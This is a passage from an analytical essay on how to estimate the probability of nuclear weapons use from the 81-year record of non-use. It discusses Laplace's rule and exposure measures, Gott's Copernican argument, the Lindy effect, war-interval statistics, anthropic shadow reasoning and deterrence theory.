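Counting crises instead of years changes the estimate only when crises become more or less frequent. The time-invariant rule depends only on the ratio of future time to past time, t/T, and the same reasoning works for any measure of exposure, or opportunity for the event. If past exposure is E and future exposure is e, the chance of use is e/(E + e). If crises continue at their past rate, e/E equals t/T and the chance of use in the next ten years is again 11%. If the next ten years bring six crises, about twice the usual number, the chance is 6/(23 + 6), or 21%. If they bring only one, it is 1/(23 + 1), or 4%.

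Another measure is state-years, which counts each year that each state has had nuclear weapons. Counting from each state's first test, and leaving out Israel and South Africa, the total so far is 460. The eight states counted will add another 80 in the next ten years. One could also count pairs of states, since a nuclear exchange needs two. All the confrontations in *Threading the Needle* were within four pairs: the United States and Russia (or the Soviet Union), Russia and China, India and Pakistan, and the United States and North Korea. The table shows the result of applying the general rule to each measure, assuming that no state gains or gives up the bomb.

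| Measure of exposure | Total so far | Next ten years | Chance of use in the next ten years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Years since August 1945 | 81 | 10 | 11.0% |
| State-years of possession | 460 | 80 | 14.8% |
| Pair-years, four pairs of rivals | 187 | 40 | 17.6% |
| Pair-years, all pairs of armed states | 1,239 | 280 | 18.4% |

The estimates rise because more states have nuclear weapons now than on average since 1945. Whether they should rise depends on what causes nuclear use. Counting all pairs of nuclear states implausibly treats Britain and France as being as likely to attack each other as India and Pakistan. Counting state-years makes more sense if the main danger is a lapse of control inside one country, although even then a new arsenal with untested safeguards may deserve more weight than an old one.

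### Trials that are not alike

All these estimates assume that the trials are exchangeable, meaning that each is equally informative about every other, so reordering them would not change anyone's expectations. The trials are still not independent in the everyday sense, because each one that passes without nuclear use is evidence about the rate they share and so lowers the estimate for the next.

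Crises should not count as equal trials because some are much more dangerous than others. *How to Think About Nuclear Crises* classifies them by whether either side has a reason to use nuclear weapons first and by how well leaders can control escalation. The risk was low at Doklam, where leaders had control and little reason to strike first. The article puts the risk highest in a possible crisis between the United States and North Korea, where both dangers would be present. The risk was intermediate in the Cuban missile crisis, where events might have slipped out of control, and in the 1999 Kargil War between India and Pakistan, where the worry was deliberate first use. Even twenty crises like Doklam that ended without nuclear use would be weak evidence about the risk in a Korean crisis. Leaders should also be more willing to enter safer crises, even over small stakes, so a list of past crises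 probably includes a disproportionate number of safer ones.

Counting wars as trials poses a similar problem. Avey's *Tempting Fate* cites a count of sixteen wars between a nuclear-armed state and one without nuclear weapons from 1945 to 2010. Laplace's rule gives a 1/18, or 5.6%, chance of nuclear use in the next such war. But Avey argues that the states without nuclear weapons fought in ways they expected to leave their opponent little reason for a nuclear strike, and that most were too weak to threaten its survival. If he is right, these sixteen wars are little evidence of what a nuclear-armed state would do if it faced conquest.

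One remedy is to give trials unequal weights. Lundgren does this by counting all the other Cold War crises together as equal to one more Cuban Missile Crisis. He also weights mishaps, assigning one unit of risk to a mishap during a crisis, half a unit to a mishap at any other time, and five units to a false warning that leaves leaders fifteen minutes or less to decide whether to retaliate. These weights are his own judgements, and there is no obvious way to check them. Hellman points out that crises, unlike a cooling pump that either works or fails, vary continuously in severity, and that it is often hard to tell which of two was riskier.

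Weighting can also leave little exposure to learn from. If all past crises together count as only two Cuban Missile Crises, the general rule gives a one in three chance of nuclear use in another crisis as dangerous as that one. Most of that estimate comes from the virtual success, and Lundgren's own prior gave 7.5% instead.

### The same few actors

Kroenig's data contain 52 observations from only 20 crises. Some crises involved several pairs of states, which makes 26 pairs, and each pair appears twice, once from each side. Higgins and colleagues object that counting each pair twice exaggerates the evidence unless the analysis corrects for it, because one side's victory rules out the other's. For non-use, all the observations from one crisis are duplicates, because they record the same absence of a nuclear attack. Treating the 52 as separate trials would lower the 95% upper bound on the chance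 of nuclear use per trial from 14% to under 6% without any new evidence.

Separate crises can overlap too. Kroenig counts the Berlin confrontations of 1958–59 and 1961 as two, but *Threading the Needle* records that in both, the Soviets demanded that the Americans leave West Berlin and sign a peace treaty with East Germany. Ada might call that one trial and Byron two. In Kargil and the standoff of 2001–02, the same two countries were also in dispute over Kashmir, and neither the nuclear nor the conventional balance had changed much in between. Anything that kept the first crisis from going nuclear was probably still there in the second.

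Pairs of rivals are also "almost never isolated" from other states, as Beardsley and colleagues note. *A Century of International Crisis Behavior* (2026) devotes a chapter to how crises cluster and spread.

The effect on the upper bound can be large. *Threading the Needle* lists ten crises among its four pairs of rivals. If the ten were independent trials with the same risk, the 95% upper bound would be 26% per crisis. If the outcome depended entirely on the rivalry, so that later crises repeated the first, there would be only four trials and the bound would be 53%. The real evidence is equivalent to somewhere between four and ten independent trials.

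A similar problem arises if the decision depends mostly on the president's temperament. Fourteen people have been president of the United States since the bombing of Nagasaki, and none has used a nuclear weapon in that time, so 81 years of American restraint amount to 14 trials. The upper bound on the chance that the next president would use a nuclear weapon is then about 19%.

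## Does the length of the nuclear peace predict how much longer it will last?

The Copernican argument predicts how much longer something will last from its present age alone. J. Richard Gott thought of it in the summer of 1969, when he visited the Berlin Wall, which was then eight years old. In *A grim reckoning*, Gott (1997) recalls that he had no special knowledge of East–West relations and had not come to see the Wall go up or come down, so he treated his visit as a random moment in the Wall's life, with a 50% chance of falling in the middle half. The Wall's future would be three times as long as its past at the start of that middle half, when a quarter of its life was over, and a third as long as its past at the end. Gott told a friend that the Wall had a 50% chance of lasting another 2⅔ to 24 years. It came down 20 years later.

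Gott (1993), in *Implications of the Copernican principle for our future prospects*, turned this into a general rule and raised the confidence level from 50% to 95%. A random moment has a 95% chance of falling in the middle 95% of a thing's life, and if it does, the thing's future is between 1/39 and 39 times as long as its past. Gott applied this to the human species, which is about 200,000 years old, and estimated a total lifespan of between 0.2 million and 8 million years.

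After 81 years of non-use, Gott's rule gives a 50% chance that the next nuclear use is between 27 and 243 years away. The 95% interval is much wider, from about 2 years to 3,159.

Gott tested the rule on the 44 Broadway and off-Broadway plays running on the day his 1993 paper came out. *The Will Rogers Follies* had been open for 757 days and closed after another 101. *Kiss of the Spider Woman* had been open for 24 days and ran for another 765, or 32 times as long. *The Lindy Effect* (Ord 2023) reports that 42 of the plays had closed by 2016, all within their 95% intervals. Gott also predicted how long the 313 world leaders in power that day would stay in office, and 94% of these predictions came true, assuming the few leaders still in office in 2016 will not rule past the age of 100.

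### Why the tests prove little

The physicist Carlton Caves thinks these successes were guaranteed. About half of the things in progress at any moment, whatever their ages, are in the first half of their lives and will therefore last longer than they already have. Caves (2008), in *Predicting future duration from present age*, points out that this is true of plays, governments and dogs, but useless for predicting how long any one of them will last. Once we know a dog's age, we should compare it with other dogs of that age. How many of those live to twice that age depends on how long dogs live.

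In 1999 Caves listed 24 dogs belonging to people in his department, six of them over ten years old. For each of those six, he offered to bet Gott $1,000, at two to one in Gott's favour, that the dog would not live to twice its age. Gott's rule gave each dog a 50% chance of doing so, so by that rule the six bets would have earned Gott $3,000 on average. Gott declined, arguing partly that his rule applied only to a dog picked at random from the whole list. By 2008 all six dogs had died.

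Nuclear non-use is like one dog of known age, except that nobody has a table of how long such periods last. The lack of data is Gott's best defence, since he recommends the rule mainly for such cases. Caves accepts the rule for something with no identifiable time scale, but he shows that it then requires a prior for the total duration, D, that is proportional to 1/D².

Gott has a derivation that seems to assume less. He starts with a prior proportional to 1/D, where D is the total duration, which gives equal weight to every tenfold range of durations. He then multiplies by another 1/D, because a thing that lasts longer has more ages at which a visitor might find it, and so a smaller chance of being found at exactly its present age. Caves objects that a visitor who arrives at random is also more likely, in proportion to D, to find the thing still in existence, so the two effects cancel. Learning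 a thing's age then rules out durations shorter than that age and leaves the relative weights of the others unchanged.

### The same rule again

If non-use has lasted T years, Gott's rule gives a chance of 1/(1 + t/T) that it will last at least another t years. This is the same formula as the time-invariant rule, which Sevilla and Erdil derived from Laplace, so the two rules count as only one argument for an 11% chance of use in the next ten years.

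If use has a constant but unknown rate λ, the probability density of the total duration D is λe^(−λD) for a given λ. If every value of λ is equally plausible, integrating this density over λ gives 1/D², the prior that Caves says Gott needs. Sevilla and Erdil's prior, proportional to 1/λ, gives 1/D instead. Their virtual success multiplies that prior by λ, which makes every rate equally plausible and so has the same effect as Gott's second factor of 1/D.

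Both derivations make the strong assumption that every yearly rate is equally plausible initially. This makes a rate between 1% and 10% ten times as probable at the start as one between 0.1% and 1%. Someone who finds this too pessimistic for 1945 has as much reason to doubt Gott's figures as Sevilla and Erdil's.

### The Lindy effect

The Lindy effect is the tendency of things that have lasted longer to have longer futures. A book that has been in print for 300 years will probably outlast one that has been in print for three. Nassim Taleb, who popularized the effect, sees it as a sign that some things grow more robust with age. If that were true of nuclear non-use, each year without nuclear use would make the next one safer.

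Ord shows that the effect can occur without anything becoming safer. If constant rates of 1% and 5% a year were equally plausible in 1945, as before, the estimated probability of use in the next year starts at 3%, then falls to 2.2% after 20 years without use, 1.6% after 40 and 1.1% after 81. The true rate stays the same throughout, but the estimate falls because each year without use is evidence against the 5% rate. In Ord's terms, there is an evidential increase in robustness but no causal one.

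Restraint may strengthen with practice, which would make an old nuclear peace safer than a young one. Or the danger may be the same as it was in 1945, and the peace looks stronger only because we have learned more about it, in which case we were too worried then. The difference matters for policy, but the length of the peace is consistent with both explanations.

The Lindy effect can hold even if the peace is becoming less safe. Ord finds that it holds for hazard rates that grow as a power of time, provided their overall scale is uncertain enough. He also describes a model of Taleb's in which robustness drifts up and down at random, and the thing ends when its robustness falls too low. The table applies four assumptions of this kind to the 81 years of non-use. All but the random-drift case treat every overall scale of the hazard as equally plausible.

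| How the hazard rate behaves | Non-use has an even chance of lasting another | Chance of use in the next ten years |
|---|---|---|
| Robustness drifts at random | 243 years | 6% |
| Constant | 81 years | 11% |
| Grows in proportion to the time since 1945 | 34 years | 21% |
| Doubles every 20 years | 19 years | 31% |

The same 81 years can therefore support a 6% or a 31% chance of use in the next decade. To choose between them, we would need to know how the hazard has changed over time, which we cannot infer from the length of the peace.

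Ord finds that the Lindy effect vanishes if the hazard grows exponentially. If the hazard doubles every 20 years, the even-odds estimate of the time remaining levels off at 20 years, however long non-use continues. He suggests that human lifespans don't show the effect because the risk of death rises exponentially in later life.

The effect also fades if the yearly probability of use can't fall below some minimum. Someone who is certain that this probability is at least 0.5% should never give non-use an even chance of lasting more than about 138 more years, even after a thousand years without use.

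### Whether now is a random moment

Gott makes an exception to his rule for weddings. A guest cannot use the marriage's age to forecast its length, because the guest came to see it begin and is not observing it at a random moment. People who ask how long nuclear non-use will last may not be asking at a random moment either.

Asking the question on an anniversary probably does little to undermine Gott's rule. Anniversaries come round regularly for as long as the peace lasts, so writing about non-use on its eightieth is not a sign that the end is near. But if people worry most about nuclear war when it is most likely, their questions will cluster around dangerous moments, one of which may end the peace. In October 1962, non-use had lasted 17 years. Gott's rule would have given a 0.2% chance that it would end during the thirteen days of the Cuban missile crisis, whereas Kennedy's own reported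 estimate was at least one in three. Kennedy may have been far too pessimistic, but he was right not to base his estimate on how long non-use had lasted. Anyone who asks the question today because of Russian threats over Ukraine has the same reason to distrust the rule.

The present also cannot be a random moment in the life of everything at once. Brian Weatherson's *Against the Copernicans* (2007) shows this with two plays, but the argument works just as well for nuclear weapons. North Korea first tested a nuclear weapon 20 years ago, so by Gott's rule it has a 50% chance of still being a nuclear power in 20 years. The combined state in which North Korea has nuclear weapons and nobody uses any is also 20 years old, so the rule also gives it a 50% chance of lasting another 20. The two probabilities can be equal only if non-use is certain to continue for as long as North Korea keeps its weapons,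 which is absurd. Some readers replied to Weatherson that a combination of two things should not have the same prior as each one separately. That saves the rule, but it means we need to know more about a thing than its age before we can apply it.

Even if the moment is random, the method also has the weakness that its estimates can be well calibrated but far off. Ord imagines estimating every person's remaining life once a year, always giving their current age as the answer. Half of the estimates would be too high and half too low, whatever the pattern of human lifespans. But the method would give a two-year-old only two more years and an 80-year-old another 80. A life table is just as well calibrated and has much smaller errors.

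Someone who calculated Gott's 95% interval for the Berlin Wall every month would have been right for all but the first and last eight and a half months of the Wall's 28 years. The interval would have been wrong from late February 1989 onwards, when a forecast would have been most useful. Similarly, someone who applies the rule to nuclear non-use every year can be right for decades and still have no warning of the end.

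### Lulls in the record of war

There has been only one nuclear peace, so nobody can check whether such periods are likely to last longer the older they are. Wars between states are common enough to allow a similar check. *Testing the Power-Law Hypothesis of the Inter-Conflict Interval* (2023) examines the gaps between conflicts from 1814 to 2014 and finds that they follow a power law, which means that very long gaps are much more common than a single constant rate would produce. This looks like a Lindy effect, in which the longer two states have been at peace, the longer their peace is likely to last. But Ord's analysis suggests that the pattern can appear without any pair of states becoming more peaceful, if some pairs have always been more prone to conflict than others and the data pool them together.

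For the world as a whole, the length of a peace does not seem to predict how soon the next war will come. *On the frequency and severity of interstate wars*, by Aaron Clauset, covers 95 wars from 1823 to 2003, which began on average 1.91 years apart. The gaps between them are consistent with a constant rate, which would make a new war equally likely however long the peace had lasted.

Most of the debate is about large wars, which have been scarce since 1945, a pattern scholars call the long peace. Clauset counts a war as large if it killed at least 26,625 people in battle, which puts it in the deadliest quarter of the 95 wars he studied. There were 19 such wars from 1823 to 1939, or one every 6.2 years, and only five from 1940 to 2003, or one every 12.8 years. He simulated histories that kept the date of each war but drew its size at random from the real sizes. About 62% of these histories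 contained a period as calm as the one after 1939.

Clauset (2018), in *Trends and fluctuations in the severity of interstate wars*, also estimated that the long peace would have to last another 100 to 140 years before it stood out from such lulls. By then, 95% of the simulations, extended beyond 2003, had more large wars than the post-war pattern. Even with no large wars after 2003, the time needed would be only a few decades shorter. Clauset told Nautilus that a richer model, which included who fought whom, where and why, might shorten it somewhat.

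The 62% figure makes the long peace look too ordinary to someone who had a reason to expect it. In Clauset's simulations, the calm period could fall anywhere in the 181 years, but people who think nuclear weapons prevent large wars have a reason to look specifically at the years after 1945. If the 24 large wars had fallen at random over the whole period, the chance of five or fewer in the last 64 years would be about 10%. That is suggestive at best, and it overstates how unusual the long peace is, because the comparison begins just after the start of the worst war in the data. *Forecasting* (2020), a review of forecasting methods, warns of the Texas sharpshooter fallacy, named for a man who fires at a barn and then paints a target around the bullet holes.

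According to the same review, Pasquale Cirillo and Taleb draw the more sweeping conclusion that a few decades of relative peace are statistically meaningless. They argue that armed conflicts come at long intervals and vary so much in size that their average death toll may be mathematically infinite. The observed average can therefore look low for decades until a single enormous war raises it sharply.

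Steven Pinker, the best-known defender of the view that violence has declined, prefers to count deaths in proportion to population, which affects whether wars appear to have become smaller. Van Weezel (2020), in *Decline of war or end of positive check?*, analysed 570 wars between and within states from 1816 to 2007. On the raw death tolls, the average probability that wars had become smaller never rose above 37%, whichever year he took as the turning point. When he divided the tolls by world population, it passed 66%, with 1947 as the most likely turning point. Clauset objects that this calculation would make a war in Yemen count as less violent because Canada's population had grown. Deaths per person are a reasonable measure of the danger to an individual, but not of the chance that some state uses a nuclear weapon, which does not fall just because the population grows.

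Some statisticians find a change in the raw numbers. *Combining Information Across Diverse Sources* (2026) puts the most likely break in battle deaths at 1950, but finds 1939 and 1965 also likely. *Pi-Change* (2026) finds breaks at 1913 and 1946 and takes them as support for the long peace, but its method favours breaks near the start of each world war. Even a real break around 1950 would not show what caused it, and fewer large wars could reduce the risk of nuclear use without making it negligible.

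The political scientist Bear Braumoeller, who doubted that war was in decline, offered a simpler test in Popular Science's *Is War Really In Decline?*. Wars on the scale of the two world wars have occurred about once or twice a century, and he estimated that the world would have to go another 70 to 75 years without one, or about 150 in all, before we could be confident that the rate had fallen. This is the rule of three again, since at two such wars a century, 150 years without one would have a 5% chance. At one a century, it would take 300 years to reach the same threshold. Braumoeller could compare the long peace with the centuries before it, but nuclear non-use has no earlier period for comparison, because the weapons were first used within a month of the first test.

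## Does the fact that we survived to ask bias the record?

A nuclear war that killed everyone would have left nobody to count the years without one. So anyone who checks the record will find no such war, however high the risk has been since 1945. Some people conclude that the record makes the risk look lower than it was, or even that it is no evidence about the risk. *Don't Be Comforted by Failed Apocalypses*, a blog post, applies this reasoning to doomsday preachers. Their predictions have always failed, but nobody would have survived to see one come true, so for all we know they may be good at predicting.

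### The anthropic shadow

*Anthropic Shadow* (Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom, 2010) named this worry and gave a simple model of it. The anthropic shadow is the alleged bias in the historical record that arises because observers cannot find an extinction in their own past. In the model, a catastrophe such as a huge volcanic eruption happens in a given period with probability P, and humanity survives it with probability Q. If P is 50% and Q is 10%, then out of 100 histories, 50 have no eruption, 5 have an eruption that people survive, and 45 end in extinction. Only 5 of the 55 histories with survivors, or one in 11, contain an eruption. The true probability of 50% is 5.5 times as high.

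The share of surviving histories that contain a catastrophe is PQ/(1 − P + PQ), which approaches zero as Q does, whatever the value of P. Ćirković and colleagues conclude that we should have "no confidence" in estimates from history for events that would certainly kill everyone. They apply the argument mainly to natural hazards, such as asteroid impacts and supervolcanoes. They count global nuclear war among the threats to human survival, but note that we can generally learn little about man-made dangers from deep history.

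Tegmark and Bostrom (2005), in *How Unlikely is a Doomsday Catastrophe?*, had already warned that Earth's survival for nearly 4 billion years gives "a false sense of security" about cosmic disasters. Even if such disasters sterilized a typical region of space every 10,000 years, observers would exist only in the lucky regions. Tegmark and Bostrom therefore used the date of Earth's formation, which our survival does not determine. If disasters were frequent, almost all observers would live on planets that formed much earlier than ours. From Earth's late formation they infer, with 95% confidence, that such disasters are on average at least 2.5 billion years apart. They point out that this method does not work for nuclear annihilation, because that risk arose only with a particular technology.

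### Why survival is still evidence

In *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow*, Thomas (2024) argues that the shadow is essentially irrelevant to estimating risks. He imagines an Earth with one inhabitant per generation. An eruption occurs before each generation with probability P, and life survives each eruption with probability Q. Jack, who lives after many generations, knows Q and can count the eruptions in the geological record, but he doesn't know P. Thomas says Jack should simply expect P to be close to the frequency he observes.

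Thomas accepts the arithmetic behind the factor of 5.5. If Jack knew that P was 50% and Q was 10%, he should expect to find eruptions before only one generation in 11. But Jack knows the frequency and wants to infer P. Suppose he finds two eruptions in 22 generations. Among histories with survivors, that record is about 15 times as likely if P is 50% as if P is one in 11, which seems to support the shadow argument. But the shadow argument leaves out the evidence from survival itself. Life was about 79,000 times as likely to survive all 22 generations if P is one in 11 as if it is 50%. Taken together, the evidence favours one in 11 over 50% by more than 5,000 to one.

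The same result follows more simply from counting the eruptions first. Once Jack knows there were two, the chance that neither killed everyone is Q², whatever P is, so he learns nothing more about P from having survived. Thomas compares this to tossing a coin of unknown bias near a dog that sometimes barks when it lands heads. Someone who has counted the heads learns nothing more about the coin from the dog's silence.

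If every eruption is fatal, Jack can tell from his existence alone that there have been none. Thomas thinks Jack should still become confident that P is close to zero, just as he would about the chance of heads after a thousand tails in a row. An estimate of exactly zero would probably be too low in both cases. This problem arises with any event that has not happened yet, and Laplace's rule already avoids it by giving an estimate above zero.

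Defenders of the shadow often compare it to survivorship bias, the mistake of treating survivors as typical of everyone who faced a danger. Thomas gives the example of a researcher who seeks out ten centenarians on a Mediterranean diet and notes that none has had a fatal heart attack. This is almost no evidence about the diet, because the researcher would have found centenarians even if the diet were unhealthy. If the researcher had instead picked ten young people on the diet at random and all had reached 100, that would be good evidence for it. The analogy assumes that our situation is like the first study, and Thomas argues that this assumption needs a defence.

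To test it, he introduces Jill, who lives on Mars, where there are no eruptions. She studies Earth's history and could have discovered that everyone there was dead, so for her the survival of life on Earth is evidence of low risk. Jack and Jill can share everything they know about both planets. The only difference is that he knows "I am Jack" and she knows "I am Jill", and the value of P doesn't affect how likely either fact is. So if Jill should conclude that the risk is low, Jack should too. By the same reasoning, Thomas thinks that Tegmark and Bostrom didn't need to exclude survival as evidence. Including it in their model gives a stricter limit, with cosmic disasters at least 4.5 billion years apart.

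In a comment on Rose's forum post *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow* (2024), which introduced Thomas's paper, Will Howard tried to show that Jack and Jill should at least act differently. He imagined a player who draws balls from a jar, putting each one back, and dies if a ball is red. After some number of rounds, a surviving player must choose between drawing again and accepting a fixed 10% risk of death. Howard argued that the player should learn nothing from a run of green balls, since every survivor has seen such a run. He withdrew the objection after simulating the game.

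Suppose 1,000 players have jars in which half the balls are red, and another 1,000 have jars in which 5% are. After ten rounds in which drawing a red ball is fatal, about one player in the first group is still alive, compared with about 599 in the second. If all 600 survivors draw again, about 30 will die, whereas 60 would die at the fixed risk. The survivors therefore estimate their risk more accurately if they treat their survival as evidence that they have the safer jars.

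### The Cold War under two rules

The self-sampling assumption and the self-indication assumption are rival rules for reasoning about your own existence. Under self-sampling, you reason as if someone had picked a world according to its prior probability and then picked you at random from the people in it. Under self-indication, you also weight each world in proportion to the number of people in it, because a world with more people contains more people you might have been.

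The two rules can give very different answers. Suppose that humanity is equally likely to number a billion people in total or a trillion, and you learn that you are among the first billion. Self-sampling then favours the smaller total by 1,000 to one, because a random person from the larger population is 1,000 times less likely to be among the first billion. This is a form of the doomsday argument. Self-indication starts out favouring the larger total by 1,000 to one, so learning that you are among the first billion brings the odds back to even.

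In *SSA rejects anthropic shadow, too*, Jessica Taylor applies both rules to the Cold War. In her model, the world's latent risk is either high or low, and a cold war either happens or does not, with all four combinations equally likely. A cold war has a 99% chance of ending in extinction if the risk is high and a 10% chance if it is low. A billion people live before the time of the cold war, and another billion live after it unless humanity dies out.

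Under self-sampling, the high risk starts with a probability of 50%. Someone who finds herself alive after a cold war can rule out worlds that never had one and worlds destroyed by one. The remaining high-risk worlds have a prior probability of 1/4 × 1%, or 0.25%, and the remaining low-risk worlds 1/4 × 90%, or 22.5%. In both kinds of world, half of the people live after the cold war, so population does not affect the comparison. The odds are therefore 90 to one in favour of the low risk, and the probability of the high risk falls to 1.1%.

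Under self-indication, worlds that end in extinction count for half as much from the start because they have half as many people. The probability of a high risk therefore starts at 43.6% instead of 50%. But the same worlds remain after the cold war, each with 2 billion people, so the odds are again 90 to one. If survival were no evidence, as in the shadow argument, the probability of a high risk would have stayed at 50%.

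Taylor invented these numbers, so the 90-to-one odds are not an estimate of how dangerous the Cold War was. The rules agree in other cases too, because they differ only if the worlds still possible after the observation have different populations.

### Where a shadow could remain

Thomas's argument relies on the principle that if you know an event's chance, you should normally expect it with that probability, even if the event affects how many people will ever live. He expects others to dispute this. Self-sampling can violate the principle. Suppose a billion people have lived so far, and a fair coin will decide whether humanity ends now or adds another billion. You are twice as likely to be among the first billion if humanity ends now, so self-sampling gives extinction a probability of two thirds rather than one half. Thomas thinks it would be unfortunate if ordinary reasoning about coins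 depended on their effect on the population, but defenders of self-sampling have to accept that it does. In Taylor's example, however, even they should treat survival as strong evidence of low risk.

Other inhabited planets complicate this result. Commenting on Rose's post, Trammell considered a planet whose risk of extinction after its first period is equally likely to be 50% or 10%. Someone alive in the second period should lower the probability of the higher risk from 50% to about 36% under either rule. Lukas Finnveden then added a second planet with the same unknown risk. Self-indication still gives 36%, but self-sampling gives about 38.5%. Trammell replied that this gap is left over from the doomsday argument, which makes self-sampling more pessimistic in the first period, and Finnveden found the reply compelling.

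A full shadow requires a different rule, one that first fixes the period in which you live and only then picks a world that still has people in it. The probability of the higher risk would then stay at 50% however long the world lasted. This amounts to self-sampling with an unusually narrow reference class, the group from which you imagine yourself picked at random. The class would contain only people at the same stage of history, perhaps including those on other planets. Toby Crisford, who had criticised the shadow argument before Thomas did, called such a class strange and hard to define. The blogger Scott Alexander was more tolerant, because he thought any reasoning about one's own existence required strange assumptions about reference classes. No one in the discussion could name anyone who had argued for this class.

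### What a nuclear war would leave behind

Even if the shadow argument is right, our survival could hide only a small part of the nuclear record. Hiroshima and Nagasaki left plenty of people to record them, and so would most ways of using nuclear weapons again. Our existence guarantees that no war has killed everyone, but not that nuclear weapons would go unused for 81 years.

To see how much risk our survival could hide, suppose we should consider only histories that people survived. If the yearly probability of nuclear use is u, and a share k of uses would kill everyone, the chance that a year with survivors has no nuclear use is (1 − u)/(1 − ku). The table shows how this changes the 95% upper bound on u, and how likely the record would be if u were 5%.

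| Share of nuclear uses that would kill everyone | 95% upper bound on the yearly probability of use | Chance of 81 years without use at 5% a year |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3.6% | 1.6% |
| 1% | 3.7% | 1.6% |
| 10% | 4.0% | 2.4% |
| 50% | 7.0% | 12% |
| 90% | 27% | 65% |

The correction is large only if about half of all uses would end in extinction. That is hard to believe even for the years when arsenals were largest, and it was impossible in the late 1940s, when there were too few bombs. Even one in ten uses ending in extinction seems pessimistic for the period as a whole, and that rate would raise the bound by less than half a percentage point.

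### Fewer people to ask

A weaker version of the argument does not assume that nuclear war would cause extinction. A large nuclear war would leave fewer people, and perhaps very few with time to discuss probability, so anyone discussing it is more likely to live in a world without such a war. *Anthropics doesn't explain why the Cold War stayed Cold*, a 2014 post, reports that this was the most popular answer when someone on Facebook asked why there had been no nuclear war.

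The post objects that the same reasoning could "explain" why King George VI had exactly five siblings, since nobody who knows that he had five could exist in a world where he had six. Commenters replied, fairly, that an extra sibling would not change the number of people asking, whereas a nuclear war would. The post's other objection is harder to answer. If setbacks to civilization are missing from our past because they reduce the number of observers, it is odd that our past contains two world wars.

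The post also distinguishes this kind of answer from a causal explanation. Someone drenched by a sprinkler might ask why he is wet. Telling him that he would not be asking if he were dry doesn't help, because he wants to know who turned on the sprinkler. Likewise, even if survivors were bound to find a peaceful Cold War, we would still not know whether deterrence or something else had kept it peaceful.

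Whether the number of people asking affects the estimate depends on the same assumptions as before. Suppose that any nuclear war would leave a tenth as many people to ask about the risk, and that we count only people alive today. If ours is the only inhabited planet, the smaller population doesn't change the estimate under either rule. Under self-sampling, we first draw a history and then a person from it, and everyone in a history without nuclear war finds the same record. Self-indication gives more weight to histories with more people, but every history that matches our record has the same number, so the weights cancel.

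The loss does matter if there are many planets like ours and we use self-sampling with the narrow reference class. At a 5% yearly risk of nuclear war, only 1.6% of the planets would go 81 years without one, but they would contain 14% of the people asking. At 1% a year, 44% of the planets would go that long, and they would contain 89% of the people asking. The record would then favour the 1% rate over the 5% rate by about six and a half to one, instead of 28 to one.

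Even that may concede too much, because survivors of a nuclear war would probably rebuild. Michael Vassar, whom Taylor cites, points out that if nuclear wars were likely and people recovered from them, most people in history would live after the first one, so we should expect to find traces of mass nuclear death in our past. On this reasoning, the absence of such traces is further evidence that the risk was not so high.

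## How much of the record does deterrence explain?

The most popular explanation for nuclear non-use is deterrence, or preventing an attack by threatening a response that would harm the attacker more than the attack would benefit it. The economist Jacob Viner suggested the idea in November 1945, when only one country had the bomb. He speculated that if everyone recognised that war might bring nuclear strikes, leaders and peoples might become determined to avoid it. Avey (2023) traces how later scholars turned this idea into a theory of the "nuclear revolution", whose premise is that nuclear-armed states cannot win wars against each other.

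### What each side must believe

In *The Spread of Nuclear Weapons*, Waltz (1981) distinguishes deterrence from defence. Defences such as strong fortifications discourage an attack by making it likely to fail. A purely deterrent force cannot stop an attack, but it can punish the attacker afterwards, so some of its weapons must be able to survive a surprise attack and hit back (a second-strike capability). Waltz adds that the force must be able to survive without firing early in response to what may be a false alarm, and that nobody must be able to fire it by accident or without authority.

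A small force can meet the first requirement because an attacker has to destroy all of it. In 1962 the US Tactical Air Command promised to destroy 90% of the Soviet missiles in Cuba but would not guarantee the rest. If a country has ten missiles, and an attacker has an independent 90% chance of destroying each one, the chance that at least one survives is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or 65%.

The threat must also be credible. Once a country has lost its cities, destroying the enemy's cities gains it nothing and may provoke more strikes, so a ruthless aggressor might expect it not to retaliate. Waltz replies that no aggressor could rely on this. If retaliation would be 100 times as bad for the attacker as an unanswered attack would be good, attacking is worthwhile only if the attacker is at least about 99% sure that its victim won't retaliate.

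The attacker must also believe that its victim cares enough about what is at stake to risk a nuclear war over it. And neither side can believe that the other is about to strike. If each could disarm the other with a surprise attack, both would have a reason to strike first out of fear.

In *The Political Effects of Nuclear Weapons*, Jervis explains why nuclear weapons should deter better than armies. An all-out nuclear war would devastate both sides, perhaps within hours. A government losing a conventional war can usually ask for terms before the damage becomes unbearable, so starting one is less risky. In a nuclear war, nobody could count on having time to negotiate. By 1988, when Jervis wrote, the superpowers had gone more than 25 years without a severe crisis, unless one counts 1973, and he took their caution as a sign that deterrence worked.

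### The stability-instability paradox

If two states are confident that neither will start a nuclear war, a smaller war between them becomes safer to fight. Glenn Snyder described this stability-instability paradox in 1965. *No paradox here* (Bailo and Goldsmith, 2021) explains it with a model by Robert Powell. A challenger chooses how much conventional force to use. Using more improves its chances if the fighting stays limited, but also makes nuclear war more likely. The defender faces the same trade-off when it decides how hard to hit back. The danger of nuclear war can therefore help a weak challenger by discouraging a stronger opponent from using its full strength.

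Jervis doubted that the stability-instability paradox made conventional war more likely, because a challenger could never be sure that the fighting would stay under control. The paradox requires escalation to be unlikely enough that a small war is safe to start, yet likely enough that the defender holds back. The theory is hard to test because almost any limited war between nuclear powers can be counted as a success for deterrence, since it stayed limited, or as an example of the paradox, since it began.

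### Armed rivals that held back

Soviet and Chinese troops fought on their common border in 1969, less than five years after China's first nuclear test. The fighting stayed small, and neither side used nuclear weapons. Waltz reports that the Soviet Union and the United States had both considered preventive strikes against China in the early years of its nuclear program. He cites an estimate that even a decade later China had at most 160 missiles, of doubtful reliability and accuracy, and 80 obsolete bombers. The Soviets had probably located almost all of them. Waltz thinks this force was still enough to deter the Soviet Union, since a few missiles might have reached Soviet cities.

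But Soviet leaders had another reason for caution. Mueller's *The Essential Irrelevance of Nuclear Weapons* cites the historian Roy Medvedev, who wrote that they feared war with a "poorly armed but extremely populous" China. An invasion would have been a terrible prospect even if China had no bomb.

In 1999, a year after India and Pakistan both tested nuclear weapons, Pakistani forces crossed the Line of Control that divides Kashmir, starting the Kargil War. More than 1,000 people died in the fighting. India drove the intruders back but kept its own forces on its side of the line. The political scientist Sumit Ganguly attributes this restraint mainly to Pakistan's nuclear weapons, though he grants that this is an inference, without incontrovertible public statements by Indian leaders to confirm it. His colleague Paul Kapur, quoting India's army chief at the time, attributes it mainly to concern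 for world opinion. Bailo and Goldsmith think the available evidence cannot settle the matter.

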